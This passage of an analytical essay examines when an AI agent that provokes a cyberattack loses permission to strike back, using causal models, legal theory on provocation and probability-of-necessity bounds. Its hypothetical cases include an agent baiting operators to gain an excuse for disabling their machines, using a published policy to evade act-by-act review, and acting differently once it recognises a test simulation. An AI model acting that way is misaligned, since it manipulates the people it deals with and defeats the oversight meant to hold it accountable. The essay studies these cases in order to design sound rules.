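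That last comparison is weaker evidence about duties than it seems, because Du and Chen defined the correct assignment as one that takes duties into account, so a version without them was bound to do worse. Audita also did worse than other methods in some settings. With the smallest of three language models, its error was 0.111, against 0.041 for the Shapley method. On a separate collection of logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while three language-model judges did so between 41.3% and 51.1% of the time.

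The framing attacks worked as the theorems predict: in 600 simulated incidents, the attacker always raised the victim's degree of responsibility to 1, and the audit never found the victim culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the tests check that the program works as designed, not how it would perform against an inventive opponent. All the evidence comes from their own experiments on mathematics problems and simulated robots. No test involves an outsider who attacks because an agent provoked her.

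When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. This may be the most useful result for a defence exception, because it means people could agree about everything that happened, and everything that would have happened otherwise, and still disagree about who was culpable. The agent should therefore not decide the list of duties, just as it should not choose the variables.

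### Attackers who respond to the agent's policy

The conditional attackers so far have waited for a particular act, but an attacker might instead respond to what the agent is disposed to do. Suppose the agent follows a published policy of probing the rival each night with probability 0.5. Each probe causes the operator 1 unit of trouble. An attack causes her 3 units and prevents all probes for the next ten nights. She decides each evening whether to attack at dawn, and any probe happens at midnight.

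Over ten nights she expects five probes, from which she would lose 5 units, so she decides to attack. The agent probes at midnight, and the attack begins at dawn. If we set E to 0 for that night, she still attacks, because she decided before midnight and nothing afterwards affected her decision. The probe is therefore not a cause of the attack under the HP definition, either alone or jointly with anything else. The agent's policy, however, is a but-for cause, because if the agent had followed a published policy of never probing, she would have expected no loss and would not have attacked.

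To express this, a model needs variables for policies as well as for events. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) provides such models, called causal games, in which some variables are decisions and others are the players' payoffs. In the "mechanised" version, every decision has an extra variable for the rule the player uses to make it, and arrows between these extra variables show which rules depend on which others. In the example, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the operator's rule, and one runs from each rule to the act it produces, but none runs from the probe to the attack.

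Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the players choose their policies, which the players can adapt to, from interventions made afterwards, which they can't. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a mouse that starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. By heading right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. If the mouse doesn't know, it still heads right and its chance of success falls to 0.3. If it knows, it heads left and its chance is 0.7 again.

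Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of this in terms of repetition. Changing an event means changing it once, after the mouse has settled into its habits, while changing a rule means changing it on every occasion, so that the mouse can learn. Similarly, the operator learns nothing from one quiet night, but after a year of them she would have little reason to attack.

What each player knows is essential here, because players may know about some interventions but not others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cover this by letting each player decide based on the interventions they can see.

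| What we change | Does the operator know? | Does the agent probe that night? | Does she attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Yes | Yes |
| That night's probe | No | No | Yes |
| The policy, secretly | No | No | Yes |
| The policy, openly | Yes | No | No |

Changing the agent's policy prevents the attack only when the attacker knows about the change. So we can't answer "Would she have attacked if the agent had been more peaceful?" until we specify whether she would have known.

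Sometimes even an open change leaves the answer unsettled. The operator gains by attacking if the agent probes with a probability above 0.3, because she would otherwise lose more than 3 units over ten nights of probes. At exactly 0.3, attacking and holding off are equally good for her, and the model allows both. For such cases, Hammond and colleagues ask what holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The difference between "she would have attacked" and "she might have attacked" therefore matters again.

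If a defence exception has reviewers examine only particular acts, they will miss this kind of provocation. An agent could make it known that it will probe its rivals relentlessly, wait for one of them to attack, and then truthfully report that no single probe made a difference. If the operator learned about the policy from earlier probes, a reviewer could still catch the agent by testing its whole course of conduct as one candidate cause. But if she learned about it from a document that the agent's developers published, the agent may have done nothing before the attack.

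It is then less clear whose conduct the reviewer should examine. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a policy frozen after training is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but the policy together with its training process is. When a frozen policy provokes an attack, the reviewer may therefore have to ask the people who trained it.

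If policies count as causes, attackers can also make their attacks depend on an agent's policies. If an extortionist attacks only companies known never to pay, a company's policy of not paying becomes a but-for cause of her attack. A company should be able to adopt that policy without losing its right to defend itself, especially since a reputation for paying would probably attract more extortionists. Policies therefore need the same protection as acts, which means asking whether the agent was entitled to have the policy.

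Attackers can also adapt to the defence exception. The operator with the uptime script added her condition only because a causal link would stop the agent from striking back. If she learned of a new rule under which lawful acts never took away an agent's permission, her condition would become pointless, and she would have to choose between attacking regardless and not attacking. An operator who loses her temper when someone probes her would still attack only when provoked. The two operators have the same response type under the old rule, but only the first would change hers in response to the new one.

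## From causing an attack to inducing it

An agent can cause an attack without provoking anyone. Suppose it manages a firewall that several companies share and carelessly deletes the rule that kept the rival's operator out. The operator, who has wanted to break in for months, notices the gap and attacks. The deletion is a but-for cause of her attack, but it only let her do what she already wanted, so most people would say that the agent enabled the attack. Inducing an attack means giving the attacker a reason for it, and most accounts also require something of the inducer, such as knowing what would follow or wanting it.

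### Opportunities and reasons

We can separate enabling from inducing by writing down what the operator weighs up. Suppose she attacks whenever pg > k, where p is the chance that the attack works, g is what success is worth to her, and k is what the attempt costs. At first p = 0.1, g = 10 and k = 3, so she expects to gain 1 at a cost of 3 and holds off. Deleting the firewall rule raises p to 0.6 and the expected gain to 6. A probe leaves p alone but makes her so angry that g rises to 40, and the expected gain to 4. Either act is enough to make her attack, and the HP definition counts both as causes. The difference is that the probe changed how much she wanted to attack, while the deletion changed only her chances. (If she was going to attack anyway and never learned about the gap, the deletion caused the attack to succeed but did not cause the attack.)

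In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré say roughly that one person induced another to act if:

1. the second person knew what the first had said or done, and understood its significance
2. this was at least part of her reason for acting
3. she made up her mind to act only afterwards
4. the first person intended her to act (though they drop this requirement for someone who merely gave advice).

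The probe meets the first two conditions if the operator saw it in her logs and attacked because of it. The third is harder to apply to the operator who planned to attack on Friday but struck on Tuesday because of the probe. She had already decided to attack, but not that day, so the answer depends on how specifically we describe the attack. The fourth condition excludes every careless provocation, even when the response was predictable. That may fit the meaning of "induce", but a defence exception also has to cover attacks that the agent could foresee.

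Provocation can work by giving someone a reason to attack or by impairing their judgement. Ferzan points out that Iago does both when he tells Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful. He gives Othello a reason to kill her, and he stirs up a jealousy that stops Othello from thinking clearly. Either can be enough for blame. Hiring a killer gives him a reason but leaves his judgement intact. Spiking a driver's drink only impairs his judgement. A rule that counted only new reasons would therefore not cover an agent that kept an operator awake with false alarms for three nights until she lashed out at the nearest target.

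Giving someone an opportunity to attack can also be wrong. The hero of *Death Wish* changes only p, since his attackers are already willing to rob people and he merely looks like an easy victim. Ferzan doubts that he can be cleared by comparing him to police officers who leave a wallet lying around to see who takes it, which hardly anyone minds. An opportunity is itself a reason that the attacker did not have before, and she sees no principled causal line between giving an opportunity and giving a reason. She objects to his purpose, because in her view people who draw out criminals in order to punish them are vigilantes, and where the state functions reasonably well, that job belongs to the state.

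### What the agent expected

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which he wrote with Max Kleiman-Weiner, treats causation as one ingredient of moral responsibility and defines two others. One of them, blameworthiness, depends on what the agent believed before it acted. Let Pr be the probabilities it gave to the different causal models and contexts it thought possible. For an outcome φ, an action a and an alternative a′, let

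δ = max{0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)}.

This measures how much more likely a makes the outcome than a′ would have done. The definition also allows for the cost of the alternative, because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. If c(a) is the expected cost of a, the degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N,

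where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

Suppose the operator attacks with probability 0.1 if the agent is idle, 0.2 after a lawful scan and 0.7 after a probe. The probe costs the agent nothing, the scan costs 1 because it yields less information, idleness costs 4, and N is 10. The probe's blameworthiness is 0.6 × 6/10 = 0.36 compared with idleness and 0.5 × 9/10 = 0.45 compared with the scan, so the overall degree is the larger figure, 0.45. Idleness would have reduced the probability of an attack more, but the scan was nearly as useful as the probe, so the agent had less excuse for not choosing it. A larger N gives cost less weight, and if N is above 19, the comparison with idleness yields the higher degree. Halpern admits that the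 weight given to cost is somewhat subjective, so whoever drafts a rule would have to fix N in advance.

Blameworthiness can't replace causation, because it doesn't depend on what happened after the probe. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.45 even if the operator never noticed the probe and attacked because of an old grudge. The degree can also be zero when the agent did cause the attack. Suppose the agent knows that the operator will attack on Friday and probes her, which brings the attack forward to Tuesday. If the outcome is an attack at some time that week, its probability was 1 with or without the probe, and δ is 0.

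Beckers's 2023 account of moral responsibility for AI systems handles that case better. It requires that the agent had control over its act, that the act caused the outcome, and that the agent believed some alternative was less likely to *cause* the outcome. Under his counterfactual NESS definition, the probe causes the Tuesday attack, but staying idle would not have caused the Friday one. An agent that knew this meets the causation and belief conditions, even though it couldn't have made an attack that week less likely. If an intruder hijacked the agent to send the probe, the agent isn't responsible, because it fails the control condition.

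Both accounts start from the agent's own beliefs, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does. Halpern assumes these beliefs are reasonable, but a rule would have to explicitly require them to be reasonable.

### What the agent wanted

Halpern's account also includes intention. Roughly, someone who performs an act intends an outcome if they would not have performed the act had it made no difference to that outcome. An agent that probes to bait operators into attacking intends an attack, because it would have no reason to probe if probing had no effect on whether they attacked. An agent that probes for information would still probe in that case, so it does not intend an attack.

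*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea in three steps. In the first version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have been happy to leave the garage alone if he could have had the money without a fire. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

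The first version fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose the agent gains 3 from the information a probe provides and 4 from an excuse to disable the rival's machines, but loses 2 by probing. Probing is worth 5 in total. Staying idle would be worth 4 if it were also guaranteed to bring on the attack, so the agent would still prefer to probe. The first version therefore implies that the agent did not intend the attack, even though it would have probed for the excuse alone.

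The second version lets us guarantee several outcomes at once, as long as no smaller set would be enough. Guaranteeing both the information and the attack makes idleness worth 7, and guaranteeing only one is not enough, so the agent intended both. But if the excuse had been worth only 1, probing would have been worth 2, and guaranteeing the information alone would have made idleness worth 3. The attack would then have been a welcome but unintended side effect.

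The third version ties an intention to particular circumstances. An agent may not know whether the operator is the type who attacks only when provoked or the type who would attack anyway. It can intend to cause an attack by the first type without intending to cause one by the second. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a submarine doesn't receive the signal but happens to enter the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause it to do so.

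Intentions also depend on what the agent believes. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not kill him intentionally. Similarly, an agent might plan to bait the operator next week and accidentally enrage her today with a badly worded invoice. The plan is alarming, but it doesn't make today's provocation intentional.

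Ward and colleagues show that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence, a case they say Halpern's definition allows. Causation still needs a separate check, because the agent's model may be wrong. If the operator attacked without seeing the bait, the bait did not cause her attack, even if the agent believes its plan worked.

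They also give a purely behavioural version of their definition, which they apply to language models and reinforcement learning agents. It agrees with the belief-based version if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. This suggests a test that could not be run on a human defendant. Investigators could put a copy of the agent in a simulation where the operator attacks regardless of what the agent does, and see whether it still probes. If it stops, it was probably probing to bring on the attack. If it continues, the result is harder to interpret, because it may be probing for information, for both reasons when either would be enough, or out of habit. An agent that recognises the simulation may also behave differently in it.

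None of these versions covers an agent that is almost certain its probe will enrage the operator but would prefer that it didn't. Lawyers call this indirect intent. A rule meant to cover such an agent needs a condition about foresight as well as one about purpose.

### Whether provokers may fight back

American law on provoked attacks depends mainly on the provoker's purpose. Section 3.04(2)(b)(i) of the Model Penal Code, a model for state legislatures, bars people from using deadly force if they provoked the attack in the same encounter with the purpose of causing death or serious bodily harm. Ferzan reports that most states go further, since they require only a purpose of causing bodily injury and the provocation need not come in the same encounter. A rule for AI agents would need similar changes, because an agent can provoke an operator days before she attacks, and its purpose may be only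 to disable her machines.

Ferzan argues that even without a purpose of this kind, people who knowingly and unjustifiably create a risk of a response lose the right to defend themselves against it. She discusses a judge's hypothetical case in which a white supremacist shouts racist abuse at the funeral of an African-American civil rights leader. The enraged mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them. The mourners act wrongly, because he was not threatening anybody, but shooting them still seems impermissible. A provoker differs from an aggressor because a victim who fights off an aggressor does nothing wrong, whereas the mourners have no right to hurt the heckler even though he has lost his right to fight back.

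On this view, provokers lose the right to defend themselves only against the kind of response they foresaw. A man who expected a punch may still defend himself against a knife, and one who had no idea his remark was offensive keeps his right in full. An agent that expected the operator to shut down one server would keep its permission if she tried to wipe the whole network.

The limit has some strange results. If a man makes a mild joke about another man's mother, knowing that the son might kill him for it, he loses the right to defend his own life. If he says something far crueller but expects only a shove, he keeps the right to resist a lethal attack. Someone who provokes an attack can even end up worse off than an aggressor. A man who punches a woman may defend himself if she responds with a gun, because a bullet is out of proportion to a punch, but a man who only insults her, expecting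 her to use the gun, may not.

We can avoid these results by basing the loss of rights on responsibility for an unjust threat. Suppose Ben becomes violent when drunk, and a friend who knows this keeps topping up his glass until Ben threatens to break Anna's leg. The friend has contributed to the threat, so it seems permissible for Anna to use him as a shield. If Ben turns on the friend instead, the friend has a weaker claim to defend himself than Anna would, because he contributed to the threat. But he keeps some right to defend himself, because Ben is responsible too.

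One way to measure the friend's share is by how much he changed Ben's disposition to attack. By this measure, an agent whose probe raises the chance of an attack from 0.1 to 0.7 has a share of 0.6. It may defend the company, but with less force than an innocent victim could use. This is fairer than a limit based on foresight, but it is hard to apply when the only effective defence can't be scaled down. The agent would then have to compare the wrong it would suffer with the wrong it would do, discounting each for the responsibility of the party who suffers it. Few people would trust a provoker to do that calculation during an attack.

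In *What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?*, Farrell argues that even a deliberate provoker may fight back. If one person wrongfully forces another to choose between harming him and being harmed, the second may justly harm the first, within rough limits of proportion. In Farrell's example, a man who wants to hurt a particular woman makes an obnoxious remark, knowing she will overreact. She could have ignored it but decides to teach him a lesson. Farrell thinks both are responsible for the situation, but that her free decision made it necessary for someone to get hurt, so the man may defend himself. He must do no more harm than he needs to, gets none of the leeway we would give an innocent victim, and should pay at least some of the costs of her recovery.

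But if she can't control her reaction and the man is counting on this, he is solely responsible and loses his right to defend himself. On computer networks, the response may be automatic. If the agent knows that a rival's system strikes back at every probe without human input, nobody freely decides to launch the attack after the probe. By Farrell's reasoning, the agent would have no right to resist.

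In *Nonviolent Protesters and Provocations to Violence*, Kaplan objects to Ferzan's claim that a provoker has no complaint about being attacked, because it leaves unclear whom the attackers wrong. Kaplan prefers the view of the legal theorist Larry Alexander, who judges the provocation and the defence separately. Alexander argues that a bystander who knew the whole story could rightly protect the provoker, because the attackers are more to blame. He concludes that the provoker may also protect himself, although the law might punish him for the provocation.

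For an AI agent, separate judgement has a serious drawback. In the Western *Shane*, a rancher hires a gunman to help drive homesteaders off their land. The gunman insults one of them until the man slowly draws his gun, and then shoots him. If the penalty for the insult were smaller than the gunman's fee, he would have reason to do it again. An agent that would gain from disabling a rival's machines has the same kind of incentive. A small penalty for probing would not remove that incentive, but taking away the agent's permission to disable the machines would.

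The case against forfeiture is also weaker for such an agent. We hesitate to take away a provoker's right of self-defence because without it he may have to let himself be beaten or killed. An agent that is not allowed to disable the operator's machines can still block her traffic, disconnect its own servers or call for human help.

The agent's customers have provoked nobody, so they raise a different problem. Suppose the company stores a hospital's records, and the attack would destroy them. Ferzan thinks Iago has a duty to stop Othello from killing Desdemona, even at the risk of his own life, because Iago created the danger. Likewise, the hospital shouldn't lose its protection because the agent provoked the attack. A sensible rule would take the decision away from the agent and let a human who had no part in the provocation authorise a counterattack. This also fits Alexander's argument,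 which relies on a bystander's right to intervene.

### Provocation for a good reason

Kaplan distinguishes two senses of "provoke". In the descriptive sense, an act provokes someone if it makes them feel provoked. In the normative sense, people provoke an attack if they knowingly create an unjustified risk of one. Kaplan borrows an example from Ferzan in which Ed sleeps with Sally, with no reason to suspect that she is married, and her husband finds them and shoots Ed. Ed provoked the husband only in the descriptive sense. Evidence that the probe made the operator furious shows only that it provoked her in the descriptive sense.

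Kaplan's main case is a march against a colonial government that unjustly limits people's access to something they need. The organisers expect the police to block the way and perhaps attack, and they tell the marchers neither to disperse nor to fight back. Kaplan argues that the organisers are not provocateurs if the injustice is serious enough to justify the risk and the likely benefits of the march outweigh the likely harms. Hoping for an attack because the publicity would help their cause does not necessarily make them provocateurs. Kaplan compares them to police officers who pose as drug dealers and let buyers reveal what they were already willing to do. The case would be different if the marchers taunted the police, giving them a new reason for violence, and lacked a cause good enough to justify the risk.

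So wanting an attack can be permissible. But the marchers want the world to see what the police are like, whereas the gunman in *Shane* wants an excuse to shoot. A rule could therefore be lenient toward people who are willing to be attacked and strict toward those who seek an attack because it would permit them to use force.

### A candidate test

The following test is an original combination of these ideas, which no court has used and none of these authors proposes. An agent induced an attack, and loses its permission to intrude in response, if it meets all four conditions:

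1. *Causation.* The agent's act, rather than a baseline that somebody else declared in advance, was a cause of the attack or part of one.
2. *Reasons.* The act worked at least partly by giving the attacker a motive or impairing her judgement. Giving her an opportunity counts only if the agent meant her to take it.
3. *Foresight or purpose.* The agent wanted the attack, or it foresaw or should have foreseen a serious risk of an attack of that kind.
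4. *No justification.* The agent did not have a good enough reason to run the risk. An agent that acted to gain permission to intrude cannot claim any justification.

A suitable baseline for an AI agent is doing only its assigned work, lawfully and in the usual way. Unlike the best lawful alternative, this baseline doesn't clear an agent that chooses a lawful act hoping to provoke an attack. For people with no assigned work, such as the marchers, the baseline is not doing the act.

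The phrase "should have foreseen" departs from Ferzan, who thinks only people who were aware of the risk should lose their rights. She has a good reason, since it seems harsh to leave someone defenceless because he didn't know a word was a slur. But the developers of an AI agent can choose how closely it tracks other people's reactions, and a rule that required actual awareness would reward them for keeping it unaware of the risk.

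The penalty can depend on intent. An agent that provoked an attack on purpose should lose its permission completely. If the agent was only careless, it might be enough to apply Farrell's restrictions, so that it may disable only what it must to stop the attack, and its owners pay for some of the damage.

### Six cases

The table applies the test to six cases.

| Case | Caused, against the baseline? | Through the attacker's reasons? | Foreseen or wanted? | Unjustified? | Induced? | Deciding condition |
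|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate bait | Yes | Yes | Wanted | Yes | Yes | Purpose |
| Careless probe | Yes | Yes | Depends on the evidence it had | Yes | Depends | Foresight |
| Lawful patch | No | Yes | Perhaps foreseen | No | No | Causation |
| Peaceful protest | Yes | Yes | Foreseen | No | No | Justification |
| Removed guard | Yes | No | Perhaps foreseeable | Yes | No | Reasons |
| Conditional attacker | Yes | No | No | No | No | Reasons |

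*Deliberate bait.* The agent sends a rude but lawful message to an operator it knows little about, hoping she will attack so that it may disable her machines. She attacks. The message was not part of the agent's work, and it gave her a motive. An attack was unlikely, so an agent that was merely rude would pass the third condition. This agent fails it because it wanted an attack, and it has no justification because it wanted the attack as a way to disable her machines.

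In the *careless probe* case, the agent wants information and sends an intrusive probe, although a lawful scan would have worked nearly as well. The operator would have tolerated the scan but attacks because of the probe. The agent keeps its permission if this was the first probe and nothing suggested that she was likely to retaliate, but loses it if she had retaliated against the last five.

In one case, an operator has been getting into the company's servers through a security hole. The agent closes the hole during scheduled maintenance, and the operator is so angry at losing her access that she attacks. The patch caused the attack if the baseline is the agent doing nothing. But the patch was part of the agent's assigned work, so the baseline includes it, and the agent's conduct made no difference relative to that baseline. If the agent had instead tried to enrage her by delaying the patch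 until it would ruin a week of her work, the baseline would include a patch at the usual time, and the delay could count as a cause.

In the peaceful protest case, the marchers caused the police to attack, gave them a motive and foresaw the attack. Whether they induced it therefore depends on whether the march was worth the risk. People who disagree about the colonial government will disagree about this question, and causal models can't settle it. If the march was justified, the marchers did not induce the attack, and they would be entitled to defend themselves even though the organisers have told them not to.

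*Removed guard.* The agent deletes the firewall rule by mistake, and the operator uses the opening to attack. The agent was careless, and its owners may owe compensation to the other companies that share the firewall, but it did not give her a motive. If it deleted the rule to lure her in and then disable her machines, it is like the hero of *Death Wish*, and it induced the attack under the exception in the second condition. A company that sets up a honeypot also intends intruders to take the opportunity. But if it only wants to study them or keep them away from its real machines, it has a good reason for the risk, and the fourth condition protects it.

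Suppose a conditional attacker is an operator whose script attacks when the agent posts its weekly uptime figures. The first condition is enough to protect the agent, because posting them is part of its work. To get around this, the operator might choose an optional act as the trigger, such as the New Year greeting that the agent sends to customers. The greeting is then a cause of her attack, but it didn't give her a motive. She had already decided what she wanted, and she picked the greeting because the agent was likely to send it. An extortionist, however, does attack because the company refuses to pay. In that case the fourth condition protects the agent, since nobody has to pay an extortionist to keep the right of self-defence. The operator might claim that the greeting gave her a motive too, because New Year greetings offend her. Even if this were true, the agent could hardly have foreseen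 it.

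## Establishing what the attacker would have done

Every definition of actual causation assumes that the operator's response type is known, and so does the causal condition in the candidate test. But a reviewer can't tell from server logs whether she always attacks or attacks only if provoked, and so has to estimate what she would have done without the probe.

The quantity to estimate is the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the attack would not have happened without the probe, given that both happened. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how precisely PN can be determined from statistics about other cases.

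### Bounds from attack rates

Suppose researchers have records of many operators like this one, and chance decided which of them the agent probed. Each operator belongs to one of the four response types. Let n be the share who never attack, p the share who attack only if provoked, a the share who always attack, and u the share who attack only if unprovoked. The attack rates are then

- r₁ = p + a among the operators the agent probed
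- r₀ = a + u among the operators it left alone.

Because probes were assigned at random, both groups contain the four types in the same proportions. Of the operators who attacked after a probe, only those who attack only if provoked would not have attacked without one. The probability of necessity is therefore p/(p + a), which equals p/r₁.

The records give r₁ and r₀ but not p. If we guess a value for a, the other shares follow: p = r₁ − a, u = r₀ − a and n = 1 − r₁ − r₀ + a. No share can be negative, so a can't be more than r₀ or r₁, and it can't be less than 0 or r₁ + r₀ − 1. Putting these extreme values of a into p/r₁ gives Tian and Pearl's bounds:

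max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁.

If 60% of operators attack after a probe and 20% attack without one, PN lies between 2/3 and 1. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it lies between 1/6 and 5/6. The table shows the mixes of 100 operators that produce these extremes.

| Response type | Rates 0.6 and 0.2, lowest PN | Rates 0.6 and 0.2, highest PN | Rates 0.6 and 0.5, lowest PN | Rates 0.6 and 0.5, highest PN |
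|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Attacks only if provoked | 40 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Always attacks | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Attacks only if unprovoked | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Probability of necessity | 40/60 = 2/3 | 60/60 = 1 | 10/60 = 1/6 | 50/60 = 5/6 |

With rates of 60% and 20%, the probe was more likely than not necessary for the attack, whichever mix is real. With rates of 60% and 50%, we can't tell whether it was. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the last two mixes produce the same attack rates. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow the bounds without adding an assumption or a different kind of evidence.

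The lower bound is 1 − r₀/r₁, so PN is above one half whenever a probe more than doubles the attack rate. Courts have often treated a doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, and Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". In the second example, a probe multiplies the rate by only 1.2, so a court that required doubling would clear the agent, even though PN could be as high as 5/6.

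### Assuming that probes never deter

We get exact values if we assume that a probe never deters anyone, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". Then u = 0, so a = r₀ and PN = (r₁ − r₀)/r₁, which is 2/3 in the first example and 1/6 in the second. This is the lowest value that the rates allow, as long as r₁ is at least r₀, so the agent's defender will want to make this assumption.

The assumption can easily be false, because a probe deters any operator who attacks only if unprovoked. It must be false if probed operators attack less often than the others, but attack rates can't confirm it. In the last column of the table, the attack rate goes up even though the probe deters 40 operators in 100.

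More information about the operators can narrow the bounds without this assumption, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the operators in the second example come from two equally large groups. In the hot-tempered group, 90% attack after a probe and 10% without one. In the cautious group, 30% attack after a probe and 90% without one. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but PN is at least 8/9 for a hot-tempered attacker and at most 1/3 for a cautious one. Even if nobody knows which group an attacker came from, the lower bound on PN rises from 1/6 to 2/3, while the upper bound stays at 5/6. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) obtains tighter bounds from incomplete knowledge of the causal structure.

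### Agents that choose whom to probe

All of this assumed that the agent probed operators at random. A real agent chooses whom to probe, and may pick operators who already look hostile. Suppose an agent has dealt with 200 operators. It probed 100, of whom 60 attacked, and left 100 alone, of whom 20 attacked. These are the rates from the first example, but here they don't show that PN is at least 2/3.

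Suppose a separate trial finds that 40% of such operators attack when nobody probes them. Then 80 of the 200 would have attacked if the agent had probed nobody. Only 20 of those 80 are in the unprobed group, so the other 60 were probed. So at most 40 of the probed operators attacked because of the probe, which puts PN between 0 and 2/3. If probes never deter attacks, PN is 0, meaning the agent provoked none of the operators who attacked.

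Combining the two sorts of data can also strengthen the case against the accused. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a man has died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug looks almost harmless. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users die and 28 of the 1,000 non-users. If none of these 2,000 had taken the drug, 28 would have died at the trial's death rate without it, and the non-users account for all 28. No user would have died without the drug, so it killed both of the users who died. The trial alone would have suggested a probability of only 0.125 that the drug caused the man's death, assuming it never prevents a death.

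If treatment wasn't assigned by chance or something equivalent, experimental or observational data alone leaves the probability of necessity (PN) anywhere between 0 and 1. So a drafter who wants usable statistics needs some randomness. Probing operators at random would mean provoking attacks for research. A gentler method is to have the agent skip a random tenth of the probes it has already decided to send. The operators it skips are then comparable to those it probes, so the difference in attack rates is a fair measure of what probing adds.

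When Tian and Pearl use these quantities to predict what an action would do, they assume that people's dispositions stay fixed, which they think is less realistic in an economy than in medicine. Operators who hear about each other's experiences may change as markets do. Another limit is that PN measures only but-for dependence. If the probe makes the operator strike on Tuesday instead of Friday, PN is 0 for an attack at some time that week, even though the probe is a cause under the HP definition. Tian and Pearl consider PN too crude for cases with several stages. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tries to fix this by combining probabilities of necessity and sufficiency with the HP idea of holding some variables fixed.

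### Rerunning the attacker

If the attacker is a program, investigators may be able to run it again without the probe. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, developed a method for finding which steps of which programs caused a security violation. In their example, before logging in to a server, a user asks three notaries whether the server's encryption key is genuine and accepts it if at least two vouch for it. An adversary intercepts her request and sends his own key, all three notaries falsely vouch for it, and she sends him her password, which he uses to get into her account. Meanwhile, other users exchange unrelated messages.

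The method has two phases:

1. Find the smallest opening portion of the log that is enough to reproduce the violation, with the programs interacting as they did in the log. This discards, for example, the other users' messages after the break-in.
2. Remove the steps that merely kept a program going, which Datta and colleagues call progress enablers. The user's program waits for three replies, so every notary has to send something. But once two notaries have lied, the content of the third reply doesn't matter.

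The result is three separate causes, one for each pair of notaries whose lies were enough.

The same distinction applies when an operator attacks with a script. If her script waits for any traffic from the company and then attacks, the probe is only a progress enabler, because a newsletter would also have triggered the attack. If the script attacks only after checking that the traffic is a probe, the probe's content matters and the probe is part of the cause.

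An earlier version, *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), also requires that the violation disappear when everyone runs the program that the rules prescribe. For provoked attacks, this test changes too much at once. An operator who followed the rules would never attack, whatever the agent did, so the test can't show whether the probe mattered. Investigators have to remove the probe and leave the operator's script unchanged. They also need a copy of the script, and the paper assumes that the programs are available for analysis afterwards.

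Now suppose that another AI agent controls the rival's network. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model in which investigators can change one step and let the agent continue from there. For instance, they could replace the log entry showing the probe with an empty log and see whether the rival's agent still attacks. Because a language model's choices are partly random, they would have to repeat this many times. If the agent attacks in 90 of 100 runs with the probe and 10 of 100 without it, Tian and Pearl's bounds put PN between 8/9 and 1. The calculation is the same as before, but the rates now describe this attacker instead of a population that resembles it.

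Investigators should also rerun the original version. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a simulated online shop to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of a placebo, which repeats the agent's own action. Without this control, an investigator might conclude that removing the probe caused a change that restarting the agent would have produced anyway.

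Exact reruns are hard to get. Shah notes that models hosted by outside companies vary from run to run even at their least random setting, although a single local model with a fixed seed can give identical runs. The method also leaves out real tools with side effects. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as further obstacles. The rival's owner may also refuse to hand over the software or may supply a less aggressive version.

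### Attackers nobody can rerun

Nobody can rerun Tuesday morning without the probe to see what a human operator would have done. Investigators can ask her, but she has a reason to blame the agent, since her claim that it provoked her could take away its right to strike back. She may also not know the answer, because people who lose their tempers often can't tell whether they would have lost them over something else an hour later.

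Evidence of what the attacker did is more useful than her testimony. If she never opened the logs that recorded the agent's probe, the probe couldn't have angered her. If she attacked several similar companies that hadn't probed her, she probably didn't need provoking. Attack tools she built a month before the probe are weaker evidence, because she might have dropped the plan. If nobody has identified the attacker, most of this evidence is missing, and the reviewer has to rely on statistics about other attackers. The agent may then be able to choose which attackers count as similar.

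### Automated attribution

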